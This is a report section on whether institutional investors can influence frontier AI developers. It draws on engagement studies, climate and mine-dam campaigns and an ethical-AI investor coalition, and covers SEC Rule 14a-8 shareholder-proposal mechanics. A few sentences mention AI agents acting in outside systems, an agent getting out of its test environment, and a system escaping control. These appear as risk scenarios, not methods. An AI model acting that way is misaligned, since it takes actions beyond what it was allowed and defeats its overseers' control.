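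PRI's choice of companies also favoured success. Its staff and the investors chose the companies together, and picked ones with better ratings for environmental, social and governance (ESG) conduct than similar companies in the same country and industry. Dimson and colleagues estimate that a rating ten points higher, on a scale of 100, was associated with a success rate about seven percentage points higher. Investors who start with companies that resist every request should expect a success rate below 45%.

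The European manager, by contrast, mostly approached companies with low ratings, but Barko and colleagues found that it succeeded more often with companies that had a good record.

### From retailers and mines to AI developers

PRI's projects involved companies very different from those that build frontier models. The companies were less likely than their peers to hold a lot of cash or spend heavily on research. They spent an average of about 1% of their assets on research, and more than half reported spending nothing. Nearly half the engagements were with manufacturers, and only 73 of 1,654 were with service companies, the category that includes most software firms. All 960 companies were publicly listed, so Anthropic could not have been among them before November 2026.

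More than three-quarters of the engagements took place outside the United States and Britain, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all American. Investors who coordinate in the US face stricter rules. If they agree to act together to influence control of a company, the law may treat them as a group that must disclose its activities. Regulators in Britain and the European Union have said more clearly which conversations are safe. One advantage is that US developers have plenty of potential lead investors in their own country.

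More worryingly, requests from the fund Barko and colleagues studied succeeded less often when a company had a large controlling shareholder, fast short-term growth or a lot of cash. Frontier developers tend to grow very fast, and several of the large technology companies behind them have more cash than almost any other company and founders who control the votes. A company with these features can turn an investor down with few consequences.

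Other features of AI developers should make engagement more likely to succeed. Karakaş reports that requests succeeded more often when the company had a reputation to protect and the capacity to make the change, and Dimson and colleagues found that they also succeeded more often at larger companies. Few companies get more public attention than OpenAI or Google, and a safety framework or a board committee would cost either very little.

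Success probably depends more on what the investor asks for than on which company it asks. The European fund succeeded less often when it asked for a material change than when it asked for something like more openness about policies. PRI's projects mostly asked for disclosure, policies and membership of initiatives. None of their success measures includes postponing or withdrawing a product, which an investor would want if it thought a particular model was dangerous. The evidence on success rates therefore applies best to requests for disclosure and policies, and hardly at all to requests for delay.

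The companies in these studies also do not seem to have lost money by agreeing. In the year after the first contact, shares in companies that met the US investor's requests beat the market by about 7%, after adjusting for size, and shares in the others did not move unusually. In the PRI projects with lead investors, the companies' return on assets rose by 0.9 percentage points in the first two years and was 2.3 points higher in the third. Investors in these campaigns could tell the board, with some justification, that the change was good business. A board asked to hold back its best AI model while rivals release theirs will expect that to hurt the business. Some caution by AI developers may pay for itself by preventing an expensive accident, but an investor would have to persuade the board of that.

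The records are also old. The last of the PRI projects with an end date closed in 2018, and the US investor's files stop in 2009. Since then, investors have come under political attack for engaging on ESG issues, particularly in the US. *Climate Risk Engagements*, a study of one of the world's largest institutional investors, finds that the investor cut back its climate engagements after the backlash, most of all in industries where climate matters less to profits. The companies it did engage became more likely to adopt climate targets, but because they weren't chosen at random, it is hard to know how many were already moving toward doing so. An investor of that size can evidently cut back in less time than a three-year campaign takes.

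PRI could grade a retailer on the same indicators in 2012 and 2015 because good training and fair pay meant much the same in both years. AI benchmarks, by contrast, become outdated so quickly that an investor who wrote a scorecard for dangerous capabilities at the start of a 26-month campaign would probably have to rewrite it several times before the end. Indicators about the company's procedures, such as whether outside testers get access before a model goes into use, would last longer.

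## Campaigns that took years and campaigns that took weeks

Most of the projects behind the 795-day average were not responses to an emergency, and investors can move much faster when there is one. In January 2019, a dam holding mine waste collapsed at Brumadinho in Brazil. By mid-June, more than 200 mining companies had published data on their own dams because investors had asked for it. Climate Action 100+, the largest investor coalition on climate change, has been working since December 2017, but only 8% of the companies it targets have a full plan for meeting their own goals.

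The table compares these two campaigns with a coalition on ethical AI and with Microsoft's 2025 decision to cut off some services to an Israeli military unit.

| Campaign | Request | Companies | Result | Left undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate Action 100+, since December 2017 | Cut emissions, improve oversight and disclosure | 164 | 80% have a long-term emissions target | 8% have a full plan for meeting their targets |
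| Mine-waste dams, since April 2019 | Publish data on every dam, later adopt a safety standard | 683, later 726 | Over 200 published data within 73 days | Over 100 had not committed to the standard by January 2024 |
| Ethical AI, since September 2022 | Publish AI principles, later show how they work | 44, later 81 | 19 of the 44 published principles in 18 months | Most US giants barely replied |
| Microsoft, August to September 2025 | Stop a military unit using its cloud for mass surveillance | 1 | Services cut off 50 days after a press report | Other military contracts continued |

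### Nine years of climate engagement

Climate Action 100+ began as a five-year project to press the world's largest corporate emitters, and in 2022 its organisers extended it to 2030. More than 600 investors have signed up, according to its *Progress Update 2025* (2026). Research groups grade the companies against a common benchmark every year.

The companies graded by Climate Action 100+ (2025) scored highest on setting targets for 2029 or later. Of the 164 companies, 85% had a target for some year between 2029 and 2035, and 80% had one for between 2036 and 2050. Only 41% had a short-term target, slightly fewer than the year before. While 55% had outlined specific actions for meeting their targets, just 8% had a full plan for the medium and long term, double the 2024 figure. Only 28% had explained how they intended to invest in climate solutions.

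Actual emissions looked better than the spending plans. Over three years, 69% of the companies cut the total emissions from their own operations and the energy they bought. Only 32% of those assessed cut emissions per unit of output fast enough to match a path to 1.5°C of warming. The benchmark has no comparison group, so it can't show how much investors contributed to either improvement. Cheaper renewable power and government policy would have cut some emissions anyway, and Climate Action 100+ thinks companies move fastest where strong regulation supports investors.

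Other researchers find the same gap between companies' promises and their spending. Transition Pathway Initiative's *TPI Strategic Advisory Committee Reflection*, which covers a wider set of companies, reports that the lowest-scoring indicator was whether future capital spending matched climate goals, and that it did not improve between 2023 and 2024. LSE reports that the share of companies on course for 1.5°C by 2050 rose from 9% to 30% after 2020, while about three-quarters were still off course for 2027–28 and for 2035. A company can set a target for 2050 without changing this year's budget, just as an AI developer could publish a new safety framework without changing its training schedule.

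Some individual requests for disclosure moved much faster than the campaign as a whole. Investors raised climate lobbying with Unilever in 2023, and in March 2024 the company published a review of the positions taken by 27 industry associations. In June 2023 another group asked the Italian utility Enel for a plant-by-plant timetable for giving up coal, and Enel included one in its 2023 sustainability report.

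The coalition ran into trouble when it asked for more than disclosure. In June 2023 it began a second phase, in which investors would press companies to carry out transition plans as well as publish information. In February 2024 the investment arms of JPMorgan and State Street left, and BlackRock moved its membership to its international arm. The Japan Times (2024) reported that these decisions took nearly $14 trillion of assets out of the effort. PIMCO, a large bond manager, left too. Vanguard and Fidelity Investments, two of the other largest US managers, had never joined, according to ESG Dive.

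Climate Action 100+ (2024) replied that asking companies to act on risks they had already disclosed was a natural next step, and that 60 new investors had joined since the second phase began. Firms also left because Republican politicians were accusing such groups of breaching antitrust law and their duties to clients. Outsiders cannot tell how much each reason mattered. A campaign that needs nine years has to survive changes of government, whether it concerns climate or AI.

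Companies can also backslide. In February 2024, 90% of the targeted companies had committed to a standard set of climate disclosures. In 2025, 81% had, even though the test by then also accepted a newer standard. According to the coalition's summary, US and Canadian companies had begun to mention climate change less, which lowered their grades for targets and board oversight. Climate Action 100+ published its 2026 assessments with a warning that some measures can't be compared with earlier years because of new methods and data providers.

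*What Can Investors Do About Climate Change* (2026), a workshop report from the Financial Markets Group at the London School of Economics, concludes that the idea of investors leading the decarbonisation of the whole economy has run into fundamental limits. That is a fair reading of the benchmark. The coalition did well at getting large companies to set targets and make their boards responsible for climate, but much less well at changing what those companies spend.

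### Ten weeks for data, five years for a standard

By the start of June 2019, rescuers had confirmed 246 deaths from the collapse of the mining company Vale's Brumadinho dam, and 24 people were still missing, according to the Church of England. The Church's Pensions Board, which invests for retired clergy, and the Council on Ethics of the Swedish state pension funds had brought investors together in London on 4 March, 38 days after the collapse. The investors met again on 1 April.

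On 5 April, the Church of England Pensions Board and the Swedish Council on Ethics wrote to 683 listed mining and energy companies. With the support of 96 investors with $10.3 trillion, they asked each company to publish details of every waste dam under its control on its own website within 45 days (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Church of England Pensions Board & Swedish Council on Ethics*). The chief executive or chair had to sign the disclosure, according to Resources Review, so companies could not leave the letter to their investor relations departments. A company that couldn't answer a question was to explain what it was doing about it.

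By 17 June more than 200 companies, including Vale, had published data, and the investors were warning that they could review their stakes in those that had not (Mining Weekly's *Non-disclosure of dam safety risks could prompt big investors to pull out*). The coalition also released a list of which companies had replied and which had not (Pensions Age's *‘First steps’ taken to drive highest standards of tailings management*).

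Two hundred out of 683 is less than a third, but many of the companies had no such dams, and part of the purpose was to find out which did. The coalition later preferred to count by value, which put the response rate at 65% of the industry, including 45 of the 50 largest listed miners, according to the Church of England. A public database then covered 1,853 dams belonging to 105 companies. Nobody had built a global one before. An earlier collapse in the same Brazilian state, at a mine Vale owned jointly with BHP, killed 19 people in 2015 but evidently did not set off a similar campaign.

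Publishing a dam's condition does not make it stronger, so the investors also wanted a common safety standard. PRI, the UN Environment Programme and the mining industry's main international association sponsored one, and a panel under Bruno Oberle, a former Swiss environment minister, drafted it. The standard came out in August 2020, just over a year and a half after the process began, according to the Church of England. That is quick for an international standard.

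Adoption took much longer. In December 2020 the coalition asked more than 300 companies when they would comply, and it published their answers only in early 2022. At one point 183 companies had not confirmed that they would adopt the standard, and the Pensions Board announced that it would vote against their chairs (Church of England's *Investor Action to Target Companies Not Implementing Global Industry Standard on Tailings*). The Church of England reported that 77 companies had committed to the standard by January 2024, just before the fifth anniversary of the Brumadinho dam collapse. These companies made up over half of the sector by value, but more than 100 smaller firms had not committed.

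After the same disaster, the same investors needed ten weeks to get data from the largest companies and five years to get about half the industry, by value, to promise safer management. That promise is only a policy, and whether a particular dam is safer depends on what the company then does at the site.

### A coalition on AI that did not aim at frontier risk

The World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit that ranks companies on social goals, found in 2021 that only 15 of 100 large technology companies had published principles for the ethical use of AI, one more than the year before. Investors issued a public statement in April 2022, and in August the Alliance contacted 130 companies without such principles. Seven replied immediately, according to IFA Magazine's *The World Benchmarking Alliance, Fidelity International and Boston Common launch coalition*. The coalition started work in September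 2022 with 32 investors, who chose 44 companies to engage.

The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025) reports that 19 of the 44 companies published their first AI principles within about 18 months. Some told investors in private that the coalition had started or sped up the work, so it had some effect. How much is harder to say, because OpenAI released ChatGPT two months after the coalition's launch, and from then on every technology company had reasons to publish something about AI. Among the 100 companies the Alliance had followed since 2020, the number with principles had already doubled to 30 by early 2023, only a few months after the investors started work.

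The increase then slowed. Across the 200 companies the Alliance now assesses, the number with principles rose from 52 in September 2023 to 71 a year later and 77 in the latest count. Nine companies published principles for the first time in 2025, compared with 19 in 2024, according to the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Tech sector progress on AI accountability threatens to stall*. None of the nine builds frontier models, and they include a maker of computer mice, a data-centre landlord and several telecoms operators.

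In February 2024 the coalition raised its demands, and it now wants companies to show who oversees AI, how they apply their principles to products, and how they assess effects on human rights. It has grown to 64 investors with $11.3 trillion, but only about 24 of the 200 companies explain how they govern AI internally, and none has shown evidence of a comprehensive human rights assessment of its AI systems.

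The coalition's worst results are with the companies that matter most for frontier AI. Investors approached 76 companies, of which 52 replied in some form and 31 agreed to a meeting. Alphabet, Amazon, Apple and Meta gave at most a cursory acknowledgement. Among the US cloud giants, only Microsoft let the investors speak to its chief responsible AI officer. OpenAI and Anthropic weren't on the list, which the coalition drew up when both were private companies. The Alliance suggests that investors in listed companies could at least advise campaigns aimed at AI start-ups.

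Investors would have learned little about severe risks even from a perfect reply. The World Benchmarking Alliance grades whether a company has principles, whether they mention human rights, whether a committee oversees them and whether the company assesses effects on people's rights. Its guidance for investors also covers risk management and adversarial testing, but not what a developer will do if a model can help make a biological weapon, or how it protects a model from theft. This was a choice, since the Alliance contrasts its own focus on company accountability with others' focus on technical safety and frontier models.

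One item in the guidance comes close to covering frontier risk. Investors are supposed to ask for an AI governance body with the power to veto or change new products. A committee with that power could stop a dangerous release if its members understood the danger and were willing to use the veto. Investors could add frontier risk to this request instead of starting a new campaign, but Alphabet would first have to answer the letter.

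### Microsoft and the Israeli unit

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, working with two Israeli outlets, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Nine days later Microsoft announced that an outside law firm would investigate. On 25 September the company's president, Brad Smith, told staff that the review had found evidence for parts of the story. Microsoft had switched off some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services.

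A group of employees had already been campaigning against Microsoft's Israeli military contracts since 2024, and interrupted the company's fiftieth anniversary event in April 2025. In August, protesters camped at the headquarters and occupied Smith's office, and Microsoft dismissed several of those involved.

Investors had also acted before the Guardian's story. Over the summer, dozens of shareholders who together held a tiny fraction of the stock filed a proposal for the December annual meeting, asking Microsoft to report on how well it detected customers' misuse of its products. Some years earlier, shareholders worried about sales to government agencies had prompted Microsoft to commission an independent assessment of the company's effects on human rights. That assessment is the only one that comes close to meeting the Alliance's current criteria.

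The order of events suggests that the press report was decisive. In May 2025, when staff protests were well under way, Microsoft said its reviews had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It changed its position only after journalists produced evidence about a specific customer, and Smith credited the Guardian's reporting when he announced the decision.

Investors may still have contributed less visibly. A company that has already paid for an outside human rights review and discussed it with shareholders probably finds it easier to order another. Microsoft also knew the subject was on the agenda for its upcoming annual meeting. But the company would have faced the same story and protests even if investors had stayed silent, and no public evidence separates the effects of the three pressures. Listing this case as an investor success would repeat the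 error of crediting New York's comptroller with Anthropic's agreement with METR.

The restriction was a real change in conduct, which is unusual among the four campaigns, but it was narrow. Microsoft went on selling other services to the Israeli military, and the Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had moved its data within days of the original story and planned to use Amazon instead. When a customer can go to a competitor, one company's refusal may change only who supplies the service. An investor who persuaded a single frontier developer to hold back a model would face the same difficulty.

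### What made the fast campaigns fast

The mining campaign and the Microsoft case each had a visible event behind them. Before Brumadinho, an investor worried about dams would have had to persuade each board that the danger was real, which no board could deny after the disaster. The AI coalition had an easy request and trillions of dollars behind it, but no disaster to point to, and it took 18 months to get principles from 43% of its targets.

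The type of request mattered as much as the event. Mining companies already knew, or should have known, where their dams were and how they had built them, so publishing the data took a signature and some staff time. An outsider could check a website to see whether a company had done it. Adopting the safety standard could mean rebuilding dams, and that request took years, even though the same investors made it after the same collapse. Climate Action 100+ had a similar experience when it moved from requests about targets to requests about spending.

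Microsoft decided quickly partly because it did not need a new policy. Smith said the company does not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians, so the review only had to establish whether a customer had broken that rule. Without the rule, the company would have had to set a policy on surveillance while its staff were occupying offices.

An existing network also helps. The Church of England Pensions Board and the Swedish Council could gather investors within six weeks because they already worked with other funds and had PRI's support. The ethical AI coalition had to recruit while it campaigned, and five months passed between its public statement and its launch.

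Four cases can't prove that any of these conditions is necessary, and these four were chosen because they are well known. Fast campaigns that failed would have attracted less notice. Still, the mining campaign is fairly persuasive evidence that what investors ask for affects how long a campaign takes, because the disaster, the industry and the investors were the same for the data request and the standard.

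Company size had opposite effects in the two industries. Nearly all the largest miners answered the dam letter, while smaller ones lagged. In technology, the companies that replied only to the Alliance's researchers had on average twice the revenue of those that replied only to investors, largely because the US cloud giants ignored the investors' letters. Mining companies depend on permits, lenders and the tolerance of people who live below their dams, so they have more reason to reply than cash-rich technology companies controlled by their founders. A visible event is therefore more important for an AI campaign than it was in mining, since ordinary requests have already failed with most of the companies concerned.

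### After a frontier AI accident

If an AI system caused a serious accident and investors reacted as they did in 2019, they would send a letter 70 days later and set a deadline 45 days after that. At the current pace, Anthropic and OpenAI would release about two more flagship models in those 115 days, and the time horizon of the best models would roughly double. A safety standard that took as long as the mining one would arrive after about nine more releases and five doublings.

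The mining companies' dams stayed in place while investors wrote letters, so data published in June 2019 described structures that would still be standing, and still dangerous, in 2020. An AI developer's answer about the model that caused an accident, however, might describe one it had already replaced. Answers would stay useful for longer if they covered procedures, such as who can halt a training run and how long the company takes to notice when an agent gets out of its test environment.

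A frontier AI accident may also be hard to detect. Everyone could see what happened at Brumadinho, but OpenAI needed about two months to understand what its agents had done in outside systems in 2026. Investors could not have reacted until the company disclosed it. An accident that a company never recognises or never discloses does not prompt a campaign.

However, OpenAI's disclosure gave investors an opening to make the kind of request that worked in mining. They could have asked every frontier developer to search its own test records for similar cases within 45 days and publish the result, signed by the chief executive. Anthropic searched its own records and found several cases, so the request was feasible. An accident like that, which causes alarm but little lasting harm, leaves investors time to get information and perhaps a few changes in procedure.

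The worst accidents would leave no such time. The mining campaign came too late for the 270 people who died or disappeared at Brumadinho, and its value lay in preventing the next collapse. If a stolen model helped somebody start a pandemic, or a system permanently escaped control, there might be nothing comparable left to protect. Sparwasser Soroka and Abrams, writing for PRI, call this the evidence dilemma, in which evidence for an AI risk usually appears only after the harm has happened, when policy may be too late to help. Waiting for a disaster is reasonable only if a smaller one comes first, which nobody can guarantee.

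Investors are concerned about AI risk but have no agreed way to measure it. At an event for PRI's twentieth anniversary, 66% of those polled thought AI risk could do at least as much damage as climate risk over the next five years. Dan Firger, who advises investors on climate finance, points out in ImpactAlpha's *Responsible AI should be a top priority for impact investors* that AI has no common unit like the tonne of greenhouse gas. Climate investors took about a decade to introduce their frameworks in stages. Firger advises against waiting for an AI equivalent and suggests starting with definitions that are good enough.

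For an accident, a single page of questions that each developer can answer from its own records could be good enough. Before anything goes wrong, the investors could agree on the questions, who will sign, and who at each company must reply. In 2019 the mining coalition spent 70 of its first 115 days getting to that point.

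## Shareholder proposals on AI: the calendar, the rules and the results

The investors who wrote to mining companies in 2019 chose their own deadline, but a shareholder who wants a vote on a proposal has to follow the company's calendar, and the vote can come more than a year after whatever prompted it. In the United States, Rule 14a-8 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal stock market regulator, sets the procedure. It requires a listed company to put a qualifying shareholder's proposal on the voting card and in its proxy statement, the document shareholders receive before the annual meeting. Without the rule, a small shareholder would have to pay to contact all the others.

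The rule dates from 1942. In September 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish it, so the procedure may not last much longer.

### From filing to vote

Shareholders can file a proposal if they have held at least $25,000 of the company's voting stock for one year, $15,000 for two years, or $2,000 for three. They cannot combine their holdings to qualify. Each person may file one proposal per meeting, of no more than 500 words, and must keep the shares until the meeting. The filer must also offer the company times to talk between 10 and 30 days after filing, which suits an investor who would rather settle than go to a vote.

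A proposal must reach the company at least 120 days before the anniversary of the company's previous proxy statement. For a company that sends out its proxy statement in late April and meets in early June, the deadline falls around Christmas. The rule has no emergency procedure, so if an accident happens in January, shareholders cannot vote on a proposal about it until June of the next year, about 17 months later.

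A company that finds a fault in the paperwork has 14 days to point it out, and the shareholder then has 14 days to correct it. The company can also object to the proposal itself on any of 13 grounds. The most important for AI is "ordinary business", which covers proposals that deal with day-to-day management or would micromanage the company. A request that Google postpone a particular model would probably fail on this ground, but a request for a report on how Google decides whether to postpone one would have a much better chance.

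Zepralka, Perry and colleagues (2026) similarly observe in *The 2026 Proxy Season* that, for a different group of proposals, companies generally find it harder to exclude requests for disclosure about risk than requests that prescribe an outcome. They add that in February 2025 SEC staff withdrew earlier guidance that had favoured shareholders. The rule therefore pushes investors towards asking for disclosure instead of a change in conduct.

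To leave a proposal out, the company must explain its reasons to the SEC and the shareholder at least 80 days before it files its final proxy statement. Otherwise it prints the proposal, usually with the board's argument against it, and the shareholder or a representative presents it at the meeting.

Votes on shareholder proposals are almost always advisory. State law puts the board in charge of the company, so the company might be able to exclude a proposal that ordered the directors to act. Filers therefore write that shareholders "request" a report or a policy. The board can legally ignore a majority vote, but its directors may lose votes when they next stand for election.

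A company may refuse to print a new version of a defeated proposal if the last one had too little support. This applies when shareholders have voted on substantially the same subject within the past five years, most recently within the past three. The latest vote must have been below 5% if there was one vote in those five years, below 15% if there were two, or below 25% if there were three or more.

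### An Anthropic shareholder's calendar

Anthropic (2026) announced that its offering, priced at $83 a share, closed on 20 November 2026. An investor buying in the listing would have needed 302 shares, costing $25,066, to meet the ownership threshold for filing a proposal. Each of these Class A shares carries one vote, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Class N shares, which belong mainly to strategic business partners, carry none. A partner that owned only Class N shares could not file a proposal, whatever their value.

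Anthropic has not yet held an annual meeting as a listed company. The dates below assume that it follows the timing of Alphabet, Google's parent, whose 2026 proxy statement is dated 24 April, and meets in early June.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 November 2026 | The investor receives the shares |
| 24 April 2027 | Anthropic sends out its first proxy statement |
| Early June 2027 | First annual meeting: the investor can vote but not propose |
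| 20 November 2027 | The investor completes one year of ownership |
| 26 December 2027 | Filing deadline for the 2028 meeting |
| 4 February 2028 | Last day for Anthropic to give notice that it will leave the proposal out |
| Early June 2028 | Vote |

The vote would come about eighteen and a half months after the purchase. At the current pace, the time horizon of the best models would double about five times in that period. The vote would also be advisory, and the founders' company, with 50.1% of the votes on such matters, could defeat the proposal alone.

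Delaying the 2027 meeting would not help the investor. Nasdaq, where Anthropic listed, requires a new company to hold an annual meeting within a year after the end of its first financial year on the market. If that year ends in December 2026, Anthropic could wait until December 2027, but it would then have to finalise its proxy statement at about the time the investor qualified to submit a proposal.

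Even a 2028 vote is not certain. The investor has about five weeks between qualifying and the filing deadline. If Anthropic sent out its 2027 proxy statement before about 19 March, the 2028 deadline would fall before 20 November 2027, and the first possible vote would be in 2029. The share price also matters, because SEC staff have traditionally valued a holding at its price in the 60 days before filing. An investor with exactly 302 shares would not qualify if the price had stayed below $82 throughout those 60 days.

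Smaller holders would wait longer. On the same calendar, someone who bought $15,000 of shares at the listing could see a vote in mid-2029, and someone who bought $2,000 could see one in mid-2030.

OpenAI is still private, so Rule 14a-8 does not apply to it. Investors who buy shares in its planned listing will face the same one-year wait. Of the three companies whose model releases led the industry in 2026, only Google, through Alphabet, is likely to face a shareholder proposal in 2027.

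### How SEC staff withdrew from disputes

Until late 2025, a company that wanted to exclude a proposal normally asked SEC staff for a "no-action" letter, an assurance that the staff would not recommend enforcement if it did so. If the staff disagreed, the company usually included the proposal. This process gave both sides something close to a ruling without going to court.

On 17 November 2025 the staff announced that they would stop giving their views on nearly all such requests in the coming season. The staff cited a shortage of resources after that autumn's government shutdown and the extensive guidance already available, according to Zepralka and colleagues. They still considered only claims that a proposal was improper under state law. A company could still get a letter of "no objection", but the staff relied on the company's own assurance that it had reasonable grounds to exclude the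 proposal. Companies filed about 191 notices in the 2026 season, and 158 received such a letter.

Zepralka and colleagues found that companies did not exclude proposals at a materially higher rate than before. SEC Chairman Paul Atkins has drawn the same conclusion. He noted that shareholders had filed only six lawsuits over exclusions and argued that the staff's role as an intermediary between companies and proponents was unnecessary, according to *SEC Chairman Signals Reassessment of Rule 14a-8 Regime*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance.

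The small number of lawsuits is weak evidence that shareholders accepted the exclusions. A person who owns $25,000 of stock has little reason to start a federal case that could cost more than the stake, so shareholders may have let the exclusions stand only because they couldn't afford to contest them.

Amazon's record suggests that SEC staff review had made a difference. In 2025 the company tried to exclude twelve proposals. SEC staff agreed about five, shareholders withdrew three, and the other four went to a vote. In 2026 Amazon tried to exclude seven and none reached a vote, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). Glass Lewis, which advises investors on how to vote, thinks the absence of SEC review significantly affected Amazon's ballot.

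Seven proposals are too few to prove this, and they may have been weaker than those of the year before. Alphabet tried to exclude only one proposal in each year and Meta none in 2026. But Amazon has a single class of shares and no founder with a majority of the votes, so its ballot gives the clearest view of what outside investors think, and losing proposals from it matters more than at the other two companies.

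On 14 August 2026 SEC staff stopped answering the remaining requests, including those based on state law, and ended the letters of no objection, according to Debevoise's *SEC Ends Rule 14a-8 No-Action Review Process* (2026). Companies must still give notice when they leave out a proposal. Ending the letters may slightly help shareholders, but only those who can afford to sue, because a company that leaves out a proposal no longer has an SEC letter to show a judge.

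### The plan to abolish the rule

On 16 September 2026 the SEC proposed to rescind Rule 14a-8. Without the rule, each company's duty to print shareholder proposals would depend on state law and its own governing documents.

The agency's main argument is that it lacks the power to require companies to print shareholders' proposals. Section 14(a) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 lets it regulate how companies ask shareholders for their votes, and it now believes the requirement goes beyond this. *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026), a short SEC fact sheet, adds that the original justifications for the rule have not held up or have become less compelling. It also argues that the rule makes the SEC interpret state law, discourages states and companies from developing their own arrangements, and has become a way to influence dealings between companies and shareholders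 that it was never meant to affect.

The traditional answer to the legal argument is that the rule concerns disclosure. A company that collects votes for a meeting gives its shareholders an incomplete picture if it leaves out a proposal somebody intends to raise there. The SEC accepted some version of this view for more than eighty years. The courts may soon consider whether the law gives the SEC the power to require this disclosure. Webb and Gambetta (2026), in *SEC shareholder proposal changes*, report that experts expect litigation could challenge and pause the rescission.

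The opponents' practical case is about costs and benefits. *Lobby Day* (McRitchie, 2026), a briefing for people who want Congress to intervene, reports that the SEC expects the rule to save about $39.6 million a year, or roughly $49,000 per proposal, but puts no dollar value on any benefit. McRitchie, a shareholder advocate, replies that a proposal takes up about a page in a document the company already sends and can warn owners of a risk before it causes losses. The briefing cites research by Cuñat, Giné and Guadalupe that associates passing a governance proposal with a 1.3% gain in the share price.

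The SEC should have tried to count the benefits. However, the research McRitchie cites does not help much with AI, because it covers governance proposals that passed, and no AI proposal has passed. The case for keeping AI proposals has to rest on their value as warnings, which nobody has measured. But $49,000 is trivial for Alphabet or Anthropic, so even a small benefit would justify the expense.

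A second change would affect shareholders who raise proposals without using Rule 14a-8. They can still do so at the meeting itself, but most investors vote in advance by returning the company's voting card. Under the SEC's plan, management could use those investors' votes against a proposal missing from the card unless the investor ticked a box to prevent it. The SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8’s Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026) lists the opposite default as an alternative but does not propose it. Few people read the small print on a voting card, so the default would probably decide how most of these votes went.

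The state where a company is incorporated would also matter much more. Webb and Gambetta report warnings of a race to the bottom, in which states compete for companies by giving shareholders fewer rights. Since 2025, Texas has let listed companies restrict proposals to holders of at least $1 million or 3% of the shares. SpaceX, which owns a frontier AI developer, reincorporated there before its listing. In June 2026 some regular filers of proposals were urging Anthropic and OpenAI not to follow, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic, OpenAI Pushed to Stay in Delaware* (2026). Anthropic stayed in Delaware, but Delaware law does not require companies to print shareholders' proposals. That would depend on the bylaws, which boards can often change without a shareholder vote.

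The comment period on the plan ended on 20 November, the day Anthropic's offering closed. As of 1 December the SEC had not taken its final vote, which McRitchie thought could come before the 2027 annual meeting season. If the SEC adopts the plan and the courts allow it, the investor with 302 Anthropic shares may never reach the vote in June 2028. Investors could ask Anthropic now, and OpenAI before it lists, to write the rule's present terms into their bylaws. This would be a small burden on the companies, but their boards could remove the terms whenever they wanted.

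### How AI proposals have fared

Most of the AI proposals that shareholders have voted on were at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta. According to Glass Lewis, the number of AI proposals at these three companies reached double digits for the first time in 2026. Their average support was 21.4% in 2024, 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026. Across all US companies, Zepralka and colleagues counted 12 AI proposals in 2024, 18 in 2025 and 20 in 2026. None of the 2026 proposals passed, and their support ranged from 0% to 26%, with a median of about 10%.

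The table gives the 2026 results that Glass Lewis reports for particular requests. The last column shows whether each proposal got enough support to be submitted again, assuming that the votes shown were the only recent ones on the subject.

| Request | Company | 2025 | 2026 | Could the company refuse a repeat in 2027? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report on how data centres and AI affect emissions targets | Amazon | 20.1% | 18.4% | No |
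| Similar request | Alphabet | – | 7.4% | No |
| Similar request | Meta | – | 6.9% | No |
| Assess the risks of using outside data improperly in AI | Alphabet | 12.4% | 12.3% | Yes |
| Same request | Meta | 9.9% | 10.2% | Yes |
| Make the audit committee responsible for AI | Alphabet | – | 3.7% | Yes |
| Create a workers' advisory council on AI | Amazon | – | 0.001% | Yes |

Requests that came up in both 2025 and 2026 had nearly the same support each time, so much of the fall in average support must come from a change in the proposals rather than from investors losing interest in AI. The workers' council proposal received almost no votes, and leaving it out would raise the 2026 average to a little over 8%. Even unpopular proposals usually get a percent or two, so it may not have been on the proxy card that most shareholders received.

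Political pressure is another possible explanation, especially for the larger drop from 2024 to 2025. In February 2025, SEC staff reinterpreted the disclosure rules for large shareholders, and an asset manager that presses a company too hard may have to file much more detailed reports. Zepralka and colleagues say that many passive investors changed how they engage as a result. In December, a presidential order targeted the influence of firms that advise on voting, such as Glass Lewis.

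If this pressure had caused the drop, support for other social proposals should have fallen as well, but it hardly moved. In *Season-end Summary of Shareholder Voting on 14a-8 Proposals*, McCarthy, Sasso and colleagues (2026) report average support for social proposals of 10.2%, 10.8% and 9.6% in the three seasons to June 2026. Support for AI proposals began at about twice that level and then fell to roughly match it. The 2024 average for AI proposals came from only a handful of votes, so it may have been high by chance.

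Founders' votes make support for shareholder proposals at Alphabet and Meta look lower than it is among other shareholders. If the founders voted against the request about outside data, at least 26% of the other votes at each company were in favor. To be repeated after its second vote, a proposal needs 15% of all votes cast, including the founders'. That is about 32% of the votes outside the founders' control at Alphabet and 38% at Meta. Both companies can now refuse to print the request about data, despite its support among other shareholders.

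Shareholder proposals face obstacles besides the founders. At Amazon, the most popular AI proposal still lost by more than four to one. McCarthy and colleagues found that only 13 of the 334 proposals put to a vote in the season to June 2026 passed. All 13 concerned governance, such as annual elections for every director, and McCarthy and colleagues call proposals outside a short list of such subjects "close to a dead letter". Zepralka and colleagues counted differently and put the success rate at about 8%, but the overwhelming majority of the proposals that succeeded in their count also concerned governance.

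Glass Lewis reads the results on AI more charitably. It thinks investors want directors to oversee the technology but will not overrule a board on how to organise the work unless the filer has identified a clear problem and a sensible remedy. Alphabet's audit committee may also have enough to do already. Glass Lewis's reading fits the votes, since requests for information did better than requests for a particular committee or council. It also means a proposal about severe risk would need to show shareholders what had gone wrong.

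### Nobody has asked about catastrophe

None of the AI proposals that Glass Lewis or Zepralka and colleagues describe was about catastrophic risk. They dealt with discrimination, deepfakes, misinformation, advertising and human rights, privacy, the use of other people's data, energy, military uses and jobs. The military proposals come closest, because they concern severe harm from deliberate use. The proposal about Alphabet's audit committee could in principle have covered loss of control over a model, but a committee that mainly checks accounts would be an odd choice to oversee that risk.

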